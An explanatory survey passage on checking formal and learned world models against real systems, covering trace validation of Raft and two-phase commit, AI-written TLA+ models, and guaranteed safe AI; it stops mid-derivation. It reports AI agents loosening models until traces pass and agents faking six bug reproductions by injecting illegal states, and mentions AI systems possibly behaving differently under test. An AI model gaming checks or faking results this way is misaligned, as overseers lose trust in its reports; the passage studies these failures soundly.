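| 1 | A stands in term 1 |
| 2 | C stands in term 1 |
| 3 | A becomes leader in term 1 |
| 4 | C becomes leader in term 1 |

The model checker may insert unlogged votes between the lines. To match line 3, A needs a second vote. C has already voted for itself, so the vote must come from B. To match line 4, C needs a second vote, but A and B have already voted in term 1. No other choice of votes works, so the trace fails at line 4. As in Duhem's problem, the failure alone doesn't show whether the program let one of the three vote twice or the log is wrong.

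An incomplete trace can also pass when it shouldn't. Suppose B is switched off, and a bug makes A count its own vote twice. The trace records only that A stood for election in term 1 and then became leader for that term. The model checker inserts a vote by B that never happened, and the trace passes. If the program had logged every vote, the trace would have failed.

To state this exactly, let L be the set of all behaviours that agree with the log, with any values at all for whatever it leaves out. Let T(M) be the set of finite behaviours that the model permits. The trace passes if

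L ∩ T(M) ≠ ∅.

Requiring all of L to lie in T(M) would be too strict, because L includes absurd behaviours, such as B voting a hundred times. If the log is accurate, the real run is in L. So if L and T(M) have no behaviour in common, the model forbids something the system did and is not sound. Any overlap shows only that the model permits some behaviour compatible with the log, which may not be the one that occurred. Cirstea and colleagues mention the extreme case of a log that records only how many steps the program took.

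Leaving information out of the log also gives the model checker more to search. Cirstea and colleagues measured this for two-phase commit, a method by which a coordinator and several participants agree whether to carry out a transaction. With 16 participants and a trace of 90 events, the model checker examined 91 states when the log recorded every variable and event. When the log recorded only the names of events, a search that followed one path at a time examined about 557,000 states before finding a match, and a search that advanced along all paths together did not finish within an hour.

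The program and the model may also divide the same work into different steps. When a message from a new leader arrives, many Raft programs update the term and store the new data in one step, but the usual model takes two. Developers can log two events or let the restricted model take both steps at once. Lost messages leave no entry in the log, so Microsoft's developers let their model lose any of the messages in transit before each step.

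Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every program they checked. One came from a shortcut in two-phase commit, where the coordinator should go ahead only when all participants are ready. A programmer might count the "ready" messages without recording who sent them. If one participant then repeats its message after a delay, the coordinator counts it twice and may go ahead too early. Trace validation detected this in under a minute with 16 participants, even when the log recorded only event names. In another program, which detects when a distributed computation has finished, the first mismatches came from logging and from a model that was too strict. Trace validation then exposed a real bug, and after the developers fixed it, thousands of traces passed.

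### MongoDB's attempt

*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes an earlier, less successful attempt at the database company MongoDB. The team started with a 345-line TLA+ model of how the computers that hold copies of a database learn which changes a majority of them have stored. They planned to check it against traces from all 423 handwritten tests of this part of the database and from 23 sets of randomised tests.

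With logging switched on, 120 of the handwritten tests failed because they were incompatible with it. Logging was difficult because each computer runs many threads, and a thread has to hold several locks to read a consistent state. A thread that takes the locks in the wrong order may freeze the program. Finding suitable places for the logging commands took about a month.

Davis and colleagues checked traces from five handwritten tests and one randomised test. Only one of the handwritten tests passed. The randomised test produced a trace of 2,683 events that departed from the model after four steps, which left almost all of it unchecked. The cause was a fault they already knew about, in which the database counted a newly added computer towards the majority while that computer was still copying the existing data. They had deliberately modelled the correct behaviour, so the model was a correct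 specification but did not accurately describe the program.

To get further, Davis and colleagues changed the randomised test to avoid this fault. They also avoided tests in which two computers were leaders at once, because their model assumed a single leader. Raft allows two leaders for a short time, since an old leader may not have heard that a new term has begun. Where the program copied only recent data and the model copied everything, a script filled in the missing entries. These workarounds let more traces pass, but a pass then shows less about the program. They worried that a mistake in the script could hide a real bug.

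They also added or changed 252 lines of the model. This increased the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the time to check them from two seconds to 14 minutes. They estimated that each further model would take nearly as much work as the first, and gave up after ten weeks of engineering effort. For a separate product, the company had more success with the reverse method, in which a model generates the tests.

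### Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework

The Confidential Consortium Framework is Microsoft's platform for cloud applications that need a tamper-proof record. Its computers agree on the record using a method that evolved from Raft. The developers already had a test program that ran all the computers in a fixed order with a single clock, so improving it and adding 15 logging commands took only about a day.

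Getting most traces to pass took about two engineer-months, which is close to MongoDB's total. Much of that time went into improving the model checker and working out whether the program or the model was wrong. Following one path at a time shortened one check from about an hour to less than a second. Validating a second model, which describes what customers can observe, took about one engineer-week.

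Howard and colleagues list six serious bugs that the whole project found before they affected customers. An entry in the record is committed once a majority of the computers have stored it, and none of them should delete it afterwards.

| Bug | How the developers found it |
|---|---|
| A candidate could win without a majority in both the old and the new group while membership was changing | 48 hours of exhaustive model checking |
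| A leader could commit entries from earlier terms too soon | Comparing the program with the model |
| A leader could commit entries after another computer had rejected its message | A failed trace, then a search of the revised model |
| A computer could delete committed entries | Failed traces |
| A computer could confirm entries that might differ from the leader's | Trace validation, while fixing the deletion of committed entries |
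| A computer leaving the group could stop responding too early | A random search of a more detailed model |

The existing tests had already triggered the deletion of committed entries, but they passed because they checked only for certain errors at certain points, whereas trace validation compares every logged step with the model. The voting bug had done no harm because operators happened to add and remove computers one at a time, and years of such use would not have revealed it.

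The developers found the third bug in the table by combining trace checking with a search of the model. A trace showed that when another computer rejected a message, the program sometimes reduced the leader's estimate of how much data that computer held, which the model never did. The trace did not show whether this difference was dangerous. The developers changed one line of the model to match the program, and a search of the revised model found a sequence of 34 states that violated one of its main safety requirements. They turned the sequence into a test by hand, and the real program failed it.

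Before using trace validation, Howard and colleagues were not confident that the model matched the program. They had been correcting errors that existed only in the model, while the program contained bugs that no search of the model could find. The checks now run automatically whenever somebody changes the program.

Howard et al. and Cirstea et al. both attribute some of MongoDB's difficulties to not letting the model checker infer unlogged values or combine steps. This explanation is plausible, although the two groups share members and helped develop those features. Microsoft's team also had a smaller, more isolated piece of code to check and was willing to rewrite the model to match it.

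Developers without a state-machine model can do a simpler check. Anderson and Reza (2026), in *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison*, list the operations a request must and must not cause, then compare recorded requests with that list. In a demonstration with planted errors, 81,088 of 100,000 requests conformed. Microsoft's developers could also search their model for dangerous sequences that had not happened yet, which is not possible with such a list.

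### Models written by AI

Writing a detailed model of a real program can take experts months, so researchers have begun to ask large language models to do it. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2025) tests language models on eleven systems, each with 175 to 5,360 lines of code. Four are parts of the Asterinas operating system: three kinds of lock that coordinate threads, and a buffer. Four are distributed: the Raft code in the data stores Etcd and Redis, a replication method in Xline, and leader election in ZooKeeper. A compiler called PGo generated the other three: a queue, a lock server and a data store.

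Each AI-written model receives four scores.

- Syntax measures whether the model is valid TLA+.
- Execution is the share of the model's actions that the model checker can carry out without an error.
- Conformance is the share of logged actions in the program that the model can follow in trace validation.
- Invariants is the share of required properties that the model satisfies, such as "at most one thread holds the lock".

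A model must be valid and run without errors to receive the last two scores. The AI may choose names that differ from the program's, so another language model matches them. The researchers inspected these matches and found them correct.

The following scores are for Claude Sonnet 4, which generally did best of four language models. The researchers let it try five times and kept the best formal model it produced.

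| System and method | Syntax | Execution | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock, written directly from the code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Etcd's Raft, written directly from the code | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| Etcd's Raft, translated statement by statement | 100% | 67% | 15% | 92% |

A spinlock, which makes a thread check repeatedly until a resource is free, is among the simplest systems in the benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also modelled it fairly well, but none of their models of Etcd's Raft reached the conformance test.

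The last row has a high score for invariants but a low one for conformance. This can happen because a model that does very little rarely does anything forbidden. For example, a model that never elects a leader cannot break a rule against having two leaders. Liveness requirements are harder to satisfy this way because they require something to happen. In the benchmark, AI-written models violated 41.9 per cent of the liveness requirements but only 8.3 per cent of the safety requirements.

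*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on the same four measures, for models of five other systems. Its authors include most of the benchmark's creators. Claude Opus 4.8, working as a coding agent without special tools, scored 100 per cent for syntax, 79 for execution, 70 for conformance and 84 for invariants. The researchers' own system, also called Specula, scored 100 per cent on all four with the same language model. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 51 per cent for conformance and 17 for invariants. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the systems are different and the researchers wrote new invariants for them.

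### Loosening a model until it passes

Trace validation can reject a model only when a recorded run does something the model doesn't permit. It tests the model's soundness but not its precision, so a model that permits every behavior always passes.

Specula directs AI agents to write a TLA+ model of a program, add logging to the program, collect traces and repair the model when a trace fails. Cheng and colleagues found that the agents tend to repair a model by loosening it. The agents remove conditions, add steps or write the values from one trace into the model. In one example, an agent changes the model to let a computer vote for any candidate, and all the election traces then pass.

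The election with three computers shows why this works. Suppose C won term 2, but an off-by-one error in its logging code recorded the term as 1. The right repair is to correct the logging, but an agent can also make the trace pass by deleting the model's condition that a computer votes only once per term. The model then allows B to vote for both A and C in term 1, so line 4 no longer causes a failure.

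Specula therefore also searches each repaired model for violations of the system's safety requirements. In the loosened election model, the search soon reaches a state in which A and C both lead term 1, so the agent must find another repair. In a model of the Raft code in Kudu, a data store, an agent made a trace pass by letting a computer always overwrite the end of its data with the leader's latest message. The search showed that a delayed message could then erase committed entries. The correct repair overwrites entries only if they conflict with the leader's.

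Let O be the set of recorded traces and I the set of behaviours that satisfy the invariants. If the logs are complete, the two checks together aim for

O ⊆ T(M) ⊆ I.

Many inaccurate models pass both parts, although the first rules out a model that does nothing and the second rules out one that permits everything. Microsoft's model, for example, lets a leader resign at any moment, while the real program makes it resign only under certain conditions. The model therefore permits runs that the program can't produce, yet it passes because no trace contradicts it and the extra resignations break no safety requirement. The developers did this on purpose, to avoid assuming anything about the computers' clocks. An AI writing a model can permit extra behavior by accident, and this can go unnoticed in the same way.

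When a model violates an invariant, the model may be wrong, the invariant may be wrong, or the program may have a bug. Specula's agents read the program and its documents to decide which is most likely, then try to reproduce the violation in the real program. They are allowed to inject faults and delay events, but not to put the program directly into an illegal state. If they succeed, the run confirms that the bug is real, because one example is enough to show that a system can do something.

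Of the violations checked by running the program, 47.5 per cent were real bugs. Another 48.8 per cent led the agents to correct the model or the invariants, so this third check was necessary even after the model had passed trace validation and a search for violations.

The opposite mistake, where an agent blames the model for a real bug, is harder to catch. The agent may then tighten the model to exclude the bad state. Cheng and colleagues expect trace validation to reject the tightened model, but it will do so only if some recorded run can't be explained without that state. They acknowledge that a model can differ from the program without anyone noticing, and that this can hide bugs.

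Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, of which 207 were new. The researchers reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 by the time of publication. One bug was a deadlock that had been in the software the GCC compiler uses to run programs in parallel for at least five years. Checking a system took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours and cost a median of $57. On the five systems used for comparison, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same language model used alone found two.

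Cheng and colleagues report no false positives, on the grounds that Specula reproduced the bugs in the real programs. Reproduction is good evidence that the programs behave this way, but whether the behaviour is a bug also depends on what the developers intended. The researchers had not yet reported 160 of the 249 cases to the developers. Reproduction is also a reliable check only if the AI follows instructions. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 faked six reproductions by putting illegal states directly into the running program.

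### Requiring the next state to match exactly

Testing single steps also makes loosening harder. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) did this for the payment software of his own restaurant. He recorded 101 steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. To test a model, he put it into the recorded state before the action, applied the action, and required the resulting state to match the recorded one in all seven fields.

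The model has to produce a single next state, so in the election, a model that let B either vote or not vote after the same action would fail. The method therefore tests precision as well as soundness at each recorded step, but only if the system is deterministic there. It doesn't test whether the model can reach the recorded state on its own, or what the model does in unrecorded states.

Dubray checked the method with models whose faults he knew. His handwritten reference models passed all 101 steps. When he removed one rule, such as the one that treats a partial payment as declined, only the three steps that depended on it failed. He then had seven language models write models in three formats. The required format affected their reliability more than the choice of language did, and only the strongest language models got perfect scores. Dubray acknowledges that he was studying his own software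 and format, and that related AI models had written and audited the payment code.

All 101 steps came from runs with an emulator, a program that imitates the payment terminal and the payment company's server. The emulator and the payment software were both written for the same wrong format of server reply. A model could therefore match every recorded step and still be wrong about what happens with real payments. Dubray discovered the mistake by sending one request to the payment company's own test server. This test showed that a whole series of error-recovery steps could never run with the real service.

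## How can one tell whether a learned model has captured its system?

Dubray could compare AI-written models with his payment software field by field because the models were programs with named states. A neural network trained on a system's records is a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted until the network predicts those records well, and nobody has written down which states it distinguishes. Developers often judge such a network by how well it predicts the next step, but it can score almost perfectly on that test and still misrepresent the system badly.

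### A predictor that ignores the board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a stacking game. The board has seven columns. Two players take turns dropping a disc into any column with room, until the board is full. The state of the game is the number of discs in each column.

Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a predictor names a column at random without looking at the board. It can make an illegal move only if at least one column is full. Since each column can contain any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, the share of states with no full column is

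(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

The predictor therefore names a legal move in over 99 per cent of states, although it knows nothing about any of them.

A model that scores perfectly, by being right about every possible next move after every legal sequence, is also right about all longer sequences, because a sequence is legal when each of its moves is. But a model with a nearly perfect score can still be far from right. For example, two boards might differ only in the first column, which has room for 1,000 discs and holds 400 on one board and 401 on the other. The same next moves are legal on both, so a test of single moves doesn't reveal the difference, but dropping 600 more discs in a row into that column is legal only on the first board.

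### Comparing what can happen next

The keypad lock's states also differed only in their responses to certain sequences, 3 and 2-3. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a general theorem about this in the late 1950s. Let L be the set of legal sequences. Two sequences s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every continuation x,

s₁x ∈ L exactly when s₂x ∈ L.

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite-state machine can recognise L if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent sequences. The smallest such machine has one state for each class. For any two of its states, some continuation is accepted from one but not the other.

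A state is therefore a group of histories with the same possible futures. One can look for states in a black box by comparing the continuations it permits after different histories. Vafa and colleagues based two measures on this idea.

- Compression takes two histories that lead to the same true state, and checks whether the model permits the same continuations after both.
- Distinction takes two histories that lead to different states, and checks whether the model permits the continuations that tell them apart.

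The distinction score uses the boundary between two states q₁ and q₂, which is the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ at the last move. The model's own boundary is the set of continuations that it permits after a history leading to q₁ but rejects, at the last move, after a history leading to q₂. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model permits after the first history but not after the second. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that is legal from q₁ but not from q₂. Compression compares two histories that lead to the same state, so there is no true boundary, and the pair scores 1 if the model treats them alike and 0 if it doesn't.

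The random predictor for the stacking game allows every move after every history. It scores perfectly on compression and zero on distinction recall, so neither measure is enough alone.

Neural networks usually give every move at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as permitted only if its probability is above 1 per cent. They also can't try every continuation, so they sample 30 for each pair of histories. The only error this sampling can cause is a missed difference, so the compression scores are, if anything, too high.

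### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used these measures in 2024 to test whether transformers, the type of neural network used in most language models, could learn the street map of Manhattan from directions alone. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, and the networks had to predict the next direction.

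One network learned from the shortest routes. A second learned from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks through the city.

| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
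| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes with a detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

To create the detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's turn with a random legal one that still let the taxi reach its destination. Performance fell sharply for the networks trained on shortest routes and on routes with traffic. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes had found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

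The network trained on random walks held up much better, probably because its training included many turns that a sensible driver would not take. But it often treated two histories differently even when they led to the same intersection and had the same destination. Its compression precision was 100 per cent when the researchers compared only single next turns, but 50 per cent when they compared longer continuations.

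One objection to the 1 per cent threshold is that it can count a legal move as illegal because the move is a poor choice. A network trained on shortest routes may have learned that a street exists but give it a very low probability because it leads away from the destination. This could lower the network's distinction scores, but it doesn't explain the results with detours, which use no threshold and count only whether the taxi arrives by real streets.

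The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. They used real streets wherever they could and added an imaginary one only when a direction matched no real street. For the network trained on random walks, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others. The network's mistakes were not just occasional random errors, because when the researchers put such errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map came out much closer to the real one.

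A learned model can also score well on these measures. Vafa and colleagues applied them to two networks that others had trained on the board game Othello, one using championship games and the other using randomly generated games. Both had done well on earlier tests, but the championship network scored 0.00 for compression and the random-game network scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the moves with other legal moves, the championship network finished only 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the random-game network.

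They also tested eight language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats, but scored only 0.21 for compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often judged the same further clue possible after one set and impossible after the other. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the best compression score, 0.53. These language models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

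### From orbits to forces

A learned model can also predict a system's behaviour correctly without representing what causes it. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

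A model trained on ten million simulated solar systems made predictions that accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. But the simulation ignored the forces between planets, so each planet followed an exact ellipse around its sun. A model that only fits ellipses would have predicted these orbits perfectly, and no test on the orbits could have distinguished it from a Newtonian model.

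Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network further on a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and examined how it generalized to new cases. A network that already represented the positions, velocities and masses in Newton's theory should need little data to learn this task. They call the method an inductive bias probe, because it reveals which patterns a network tends to assume when the data are consistent with several.

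The network predicted the forces badly. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula each time. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search found Newton's law for every sample.

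A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network might have had no way to infer it from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two force readings from each test system in the training data, which are enough to work out the missing constant. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

The same paper suggests that such networks instead learn to group together boards with the same legal next moves. The researchers further trained networks that had been trained on Othello moves to output the board. The boards were often wrong, but a wrong board often had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Grouping boards this way is all that next-move prediction requires, and it is the same weakness that the stacking game exposes.

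An inductive bias probe needs a particular world model to test against. A poor result shows that the network doesn't extrapolate as that model would, but it doesn't show which model the network follows, if any.

### Why the network missed Newton's law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how the 2025 network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own set of random starting numbers, so before training the network had no information that bins 3,000 and 3,001 were next to each other. After training, Liu and colleagues could recover the bins' positions only roughly from those numbers, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. The network therefore couldn't measure distances accurately enough to calculate a force that depends on them.

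They switched the network to continuous coordinates, added noise to the positions it saw in training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and limited how far back it could look. The network fitted ellipses when given a long history, but developed internal representations of Newtonian force when given a short one.

The length of the history matters because Newton's law predicts the next position from just the last two. If the time step Δt is short and the sun is at the origin, then

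rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − Δt² · GM · rₜ/|rₜ|³.

Here rₜ is the planet's position at step t, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. A network given only the last few positions has too little information to fit an ellipse reliably, but enough to calculate the pull.

This shows that the 2025 result isn't a general limit on transformers, but not that prediction alone leads to the right theory. The researchers knew which law they were looking for and chose a restriction that suits it. Their simulation was also simpler, with one planet per system and the same value of GM throughout, so the network never had to infer a mass.

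Finding a quantity inside a network is also limited evidence that the network has captured its system, because a network can contain information without using it consistently. Vafa and colleagues could read a taxi's current intersection 91 per cent of the time from the internal numbers of the network trained on shortest routes. That network still scored 0.10 for compression, and its navigation failed after detours.

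### World models written as programs

A program is easier to inspect than a neural network. SysMoBench and Specula check AI-written models against traces of existing software, but language models can also write a model from a plain description. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write such models for nine simple games, three times each. Each written model had to specify the players, states, actions, probabilities and what each player could observe.

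Of the 135 resulting game models, 134 passed a strict mechanical check of, for example, whether the program ran, whether the probabilities added up to 1 and whether the final states were consistent. Only 28 of the 134 exactly matched the reference model the researchers had written for the same game.

The most common problem was extra structure. All 27 of Claude Opus 5's game models passed the mechanical check, but only one matched its reference. In a bidding game, it included bids that the description had ruled out, producing a model with 101 states. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the reference 8 times out of 27, and Llama 3.3, a much older language model, 9 times. The game mattered more than the language model. Results also varied between identical requests, and all three attempts matched in only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game.

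The comparison counts some legitimate choices as errors, such as describing one state as two. It also covers only the first three moves, so a game model that matches exactly could still be wrong about the fourth. The true number of faithful models could therefore be higher or lower than 28. Djaffal and colleagues also ran an automatic checklist of required content, but all 135 passed, so it did not reveal the differences.

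Such differences matter because people use world models to plan. A program that searches for the best strategy in the bidding game may choose one that relies on an invented bid. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, warns that planners can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A low error rate on typical actions therefore gives little assurance, because the planner searches for unusual ones. The survey concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe to use.

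### What "verified" means for a code world model

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Quome that asks a language model to write a world model as code. The system accepts the code as verified if it has the right form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking any declared invariant, such as a rule that stock can't be negative. A second language model may also review the code. The paper states that passing these checks doesn't prove that the code matches the real system.

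Code has an advantage over a model that guesses each step afresh, because correct code stays correct however long it runs, while the model's chances of error accumulate. If the model made independent errors at 5 per cent of steps, only about 36 per cent of its 20-step predictions would be right throughout. In three small simulated worlds, the verified programs were exactly right in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each state directly never got a whole run right.

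In those tests, the language model that wrote the code had been given the rules in plain English, so it only had to translate them rather than discover them. Verification also depended on the model's capability. When a smaller language model wrote the code, the checks accepted every program, but none was right in all the cases that the rules distinguished.

Schwoebel and colleagues also show how a record can mislead. One of their worlds imitates a software project, where the number of new bugs depends on the project's "debt" (accumulated shortcuts). They built a predictor that stored 10,000 recorded steps and copied the result of the most similar one. It predicted all eight test runs perfectly because they resembled the recorded ones. On cases chosen to exercise every rule, it was right only 30 per cent of the time.

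The language models did worse when they had to infer a program from recorded steps without the written rules. Their programs were right in at most 43 per cent of the chosen cases. A larger language model reproduced about 90 per cent of the recorded steps but got only 33 per cent of the chosen cases right. The paper attributes the poor results to the records rather than the language models. Three fairly small language models are weak evidence for that, but another of the paper's experiments supports it.

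This experiment began with 108 possible sets of rules and discarded each one as soon as it disagreed with an observed step. Some sets differed only in how much debt it took to produce a bug. For example, a rule that adds one bug for every seven units of debt and a rule that adds one for every eight agree until the debt reaches seven. Random actions rarely built up enough debt to tell such rules apart, and in two of five cases they did not identify the right rules within the allowed number of steps. When the program chose each action to separate the remaining candidates, it found the right rules in an average of 11.2 steps.

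Choosing informative experiments helped more than using a larger language model. It works well for finding ordinary mistakes, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately planted behaviours are provably infeasible to find by black-box testing.

### What a capable agent's behaviour reveals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an AI agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that this model can be worked out from the agent's choices.

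Their theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The agent can see the complete state, and can get from any state to any other.
- The probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes.

The agent's choices must not be random. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps to be achieved in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If n is greater than 1, its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

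|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot uses the worn keypad, and p is the probability that a key press registers. In a simplified version, an experimenter asks the robot to press the key 100 times and get either at most r presses to register or more than r. The robot's first action commits it to one of these goals. A good agent picks the more likely one, so as r increases from 0 to 100, it switches from "more than r" to "at most r" near r = 100p. If it switches at r = 70, the experimenter learns that p is about 0.7 without looking inside the robot or pressing the key.

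The bound depends on δ because an imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n = 101 and at most about 0.0075 when n = 10,001.

The bound is weak for rare events. If something happens once in a million attempts, the error bound for n = 101 is about 150 in a million, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about it. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited horizons or imperfect performance need not learn such transitions.

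The theorem shows that agents need a world model to plan ahead, but it provably fails for agents that consider only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

If every action has a fixed result, P is always 0 or 1 and the bound is zero, so the agent's choices determine the environment exactly. In such an environment, an agent without randomness either achieves a goal or doesn't, so the theorem requires it to achieve every possible goal of up to n steps from its starting point. The taxi experiment doesn't contradict the theorem. Its streets were fixed and its networks found good routes, but they learned only to reach a destination, which is a much narrower task, and two of them couldn't do that reliably after a detour.

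Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state and to agents that choose randomly, although random choices give a less accurate estimate.

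The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. Its central assumption is also hard to check. A tester needs to try only the n goals used in the proof, but she must know how well the best possible agent would do at each one. This depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which she wanted to learn from the agent.

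## How can a verified guarantee allow for errors in the model?

World models often contain errors that tests of their predictions miss. A proof based on such a model can still be useful if it allows for the errors. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought several plans for proofs about AI systems together under the name guaranteed safe AI. In their proposal, a guarantee needs three things:

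- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings,
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and
- a verifier, which proves that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI planner drives a robot through a warehouse at up to 3 metres per second. The specification is that the robot never hits a shelf. According to the world model, braking slows the robot by 3 metres per second every second. A robot with speed v and deceleration b stops after v²/(2b) metres, so the robot needs at most 1.5 metres to stop. A verifier can prove that the robot never hits a shelf if the planner always starts braking at least 1.5 metres from a shelf. But if dust on the floor reduces the deceleration to 2 metres per second every second, the robot needs 2.25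 metres at full speed and may hit a shelf, even though the proof is correct.

### Why tests alone are not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers can find dangerous behaviour but can also miss it. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. Many AI systems will also face opponents who search for dangerous inputs and may be better at finding them than the testers were.

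Any conclusion from tests also depends on the inputs in use resembling those in testing. For instance, human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. An AI system might recognise a test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Powerful AI systems may change the world they operate in, so Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should expect the inputs to shift.

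These are good reasons to want more than tests, but a proof relative to a world model, like any correctness proof, holds only if its assumptions are true.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if somebody succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the design |
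| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates probabilistic models of cause and effect, which people can test against models from science |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

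At level 5 there is no world model that could be wrong, but few useful specifications about the physical world hold in every possible world. A program can meet "the output list is in alphabetical order" whatever happens outside the computer, but whether a robot meets "the robot never hits a shelf" depends on the floor. Developers can combine levels, for example by using a stricter model for the robot's sensors than for the people around it.

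### Allowing more than the system does

The simplest way to allow for error is to make the model more permissive. Instead of fixing the deceleration at 3, the engineer can let it take any value from 2 to 4 and change from moment to moment. The robot then always stops within 2.25 metres, so the verifier can prove that braking at that distance is safe. The proof covers clean floors, dusty floors and floors with patches of dust, so nobody has to predict which the robot will meet.

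A model that is permissive enough is sound, so anything it rules out can't happen in the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same idea when they ask for a "sound abstraction". In one, each physical state corresponds to one or more simplified states, and whenever the physical system can take a step, the simplified system can take a matching one. Every real run therefore has a matching run in the abstraction.

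They recommend nondeterminism especially for modelling people, because a model that predicts human behaviour accurately would probably be too complex for anyone to understand. The warehouse model can let a worker walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second instead of predicting her path, and the verifier then has to show that the robot is safe however she moves within that limit.

A more permissive model makes the proof harder. A worker who can walk anywhere can walk into a parked robot, so no planner can guarantee that they never touch. The engineer has to weaken the specification, for example to "the robot is never moving when it touches someone". If the model also allowed for brakes that fail completely, only a robot that never moves could be proved to meet this weaker specification.

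The remaining assumption is that the real behaviour stays within the model's limits. The engineer can make this more plausible by choosing wider limits, but finite testing can't confirm it. If a puddle of oil reduces the deceleration to 0.5, which is outside the limits, the proof no longer applies.

### Keeping several models

An engineer who doesn't know which model is right can keep several and weight them by plausibility. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses such weights to put an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm.

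One argument starts with an imagined committee whose members have different theories about the world, all equally consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the danger, the others may outweigh the member who is right, and the average may be too low. The highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the right member's.

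In practice the evidence favours some theories over others. Let w(τ) be the posterior probability of theory τ, and h(τ) the probability of harm that it predicts for an action. Bengio and colleagues first consider independent observations that all come from the same distribution. Given enough of them, the true theory τ* ends up with the largest posterior. Let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product w(τ) × h(τ). Then

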